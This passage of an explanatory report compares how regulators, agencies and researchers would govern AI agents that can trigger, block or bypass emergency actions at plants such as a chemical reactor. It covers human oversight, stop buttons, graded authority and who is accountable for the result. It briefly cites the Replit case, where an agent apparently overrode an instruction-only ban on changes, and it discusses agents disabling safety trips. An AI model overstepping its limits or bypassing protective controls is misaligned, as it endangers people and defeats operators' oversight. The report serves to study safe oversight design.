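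The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but whether it classes an agent as high-risk depends on where the agent works. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so an agent that closed valves on a gas network could qualify. Private chemical reactors are not on that list, so an agent there would be high-risk only by another route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that an outside body must assess. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and a year later for products, but the EU moved to delay them to December 2027 and August 2028.

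Under the Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. People must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The Act does not generally require human approval in advance.

This fits awkwardly with ONR's rule. A designer could probably satisfy both on the imaginary reactor by having the stop button disconnect the agent but leave the feed valve closed until the normal reset. The vent is harder, because gas would keep escaping if the stop button left it open.

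The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers a model that stops learning before it enters service. Autonomous machines must not act beyond their defined task, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, so a manufacturer could not let an agent block one. The regulation mainly concerns machines with moving parts, so it would apply more naturally to an AI that stops the reactor's stirrer than to one that opens the reactor's vent.

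### Proposals for graded authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend on the task, including how critical it is and whether its effects are reversible. Agents could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. They would get access to critical infrastructure only for the duration of a task that requires it, with human approval where appropriate.

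The proposal also says that when a delegated task goes wrong, the system can hand it to another agent if the effects are reversible. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system must end it immediately or call a human. Ending the task could be a mistake on the reactor. If an agent has stopped the feed but failed to inject the quench, the reaction is still running, and taking away the agent's permissions does not cool the vessel. Tomašev and colleagues recognise, however, that urgent cases need an immediate response planned in advance, which a trip provides.

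*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an institution has approved beforehand. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The agent may take these actions on its own. It must ask before taking an action at the boundary, and if an action is outside the envelope, it must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing.

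An agent often cannot be sure that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more severe actions:

act alone only if Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(severity)

Here α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The earlier formula for the reactor gave the quench and the vent almost the same threshold, but that is compatible with α if the company writes its evidence rule carefully. If the rule allows venting when the chance of a runaway is above 5 percent, the agent could be 99 percent confident that the rule permits venting while still thinking a runaway is unlikely. If the rule instead required near-certainty of a runaway, the agent would often wait until venting was too late.

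Armesto and Kolb also show why approving each action separately is not enough. An institution may let the same person draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. Similarly, a company might let an agent increase the reactor's feed and request a bypass, but not increase the feed while the bypass is active. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it in a working system. They also caution that an authorised action is only as good as the policy behind it.

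AI developers also publish rules for their own models. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also absolutely forbids them to help attack critical infrastructure or safety systems. These absolute rules limit Claude's own actions but do not require it to prevent harm, so it can always comply with them by refusing to act. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to minimise irreversible side effects and to make changes easy to undo where possible.

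Such caution makes sense for an agent that edits files, but on the reactor, refusing to vent can be as irreversible as venting, and a pause could use up the last safe minute. Developers also implement these rules largely through training, which does not physically prevent anything. A company that relied on them to protect a trip would repeat the mistake at Replit, where the ban on changes was only an instruction to the agent.

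### Who may act, and who answers for it

Applied to an agent at a plant, the documents give these answers:

| Source | May it start an emergency action? | May it block or bypass one? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | No, if it is a language model | No, if it is a language model | Humans |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Only with prior human approval, if at all | Only with prior human approval, if at all | People the organisation names in advance |
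| Adelard | Yes, with a conventional or human backup | A simple model may veto another AI's output | Left for future principles |
| ONR (draft) | Only if it passes the tests for any safety system | Almost never | The holder of the site licence |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it meets the duties that apply | No specific rule | Supplier and user, each for their own duties |
| Tomašev and colleagues | With temporary permission, and human approval where appropriate | The same | Whoever accepts responsibility when the task is delegated |
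| Armesto and Kolb | If the institution has approved it beforehand | The same | Whoever the institution's policy names |

The sources disagree most about whether AI should be able to start a safety action. CISA and its partners would keep language models out of safety decisions, whereas Adelard can imagine letting an AI trigger a trip if there is a backup. They differ partly because they were asked to consider different settings. The cyber agencies advise companies of every kind, many of which have no safety engineers to build a reliable backup. Adelard writes for an industry where a regulator examines each design before a plant may use it.

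There is less disagreement about bypasses, but only ONR deals with them in detail. The two proposals for graded authority treat a bypass like any other action that someone might approve. A company using them would have to add its own rule barring the agent from disabling the equipment that protects people from the agent's mistakes.

None of these documents holds the agent itself accountable for an accident. ONR says the company that holds the nuclear site licence has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe responsibility for managing the risks of agents as spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. They conclude that none of these can ensure on its own that an agent is reliable.

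Several companies may have to work on an agent's safety while one of them is responsible for the plant. The danger is that each company assumes another has checked the agent. A similar failure occurred among the teams of agents that wrote the sepsis program. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that when several agents contribute to a decision, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused an error. They recommend assigning responsibility in advance and keeping a single log of messages between the agents.

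Holding the operator who approved the action responsible would be easy but often unfair. An operator who had 30 seconds and saw only the agent's own summary could have done little to prevent a mistaken release. The plant's owner chose to connect the agent to the vent, decided what the operator would see, and could have installed equipment to catch the gas.
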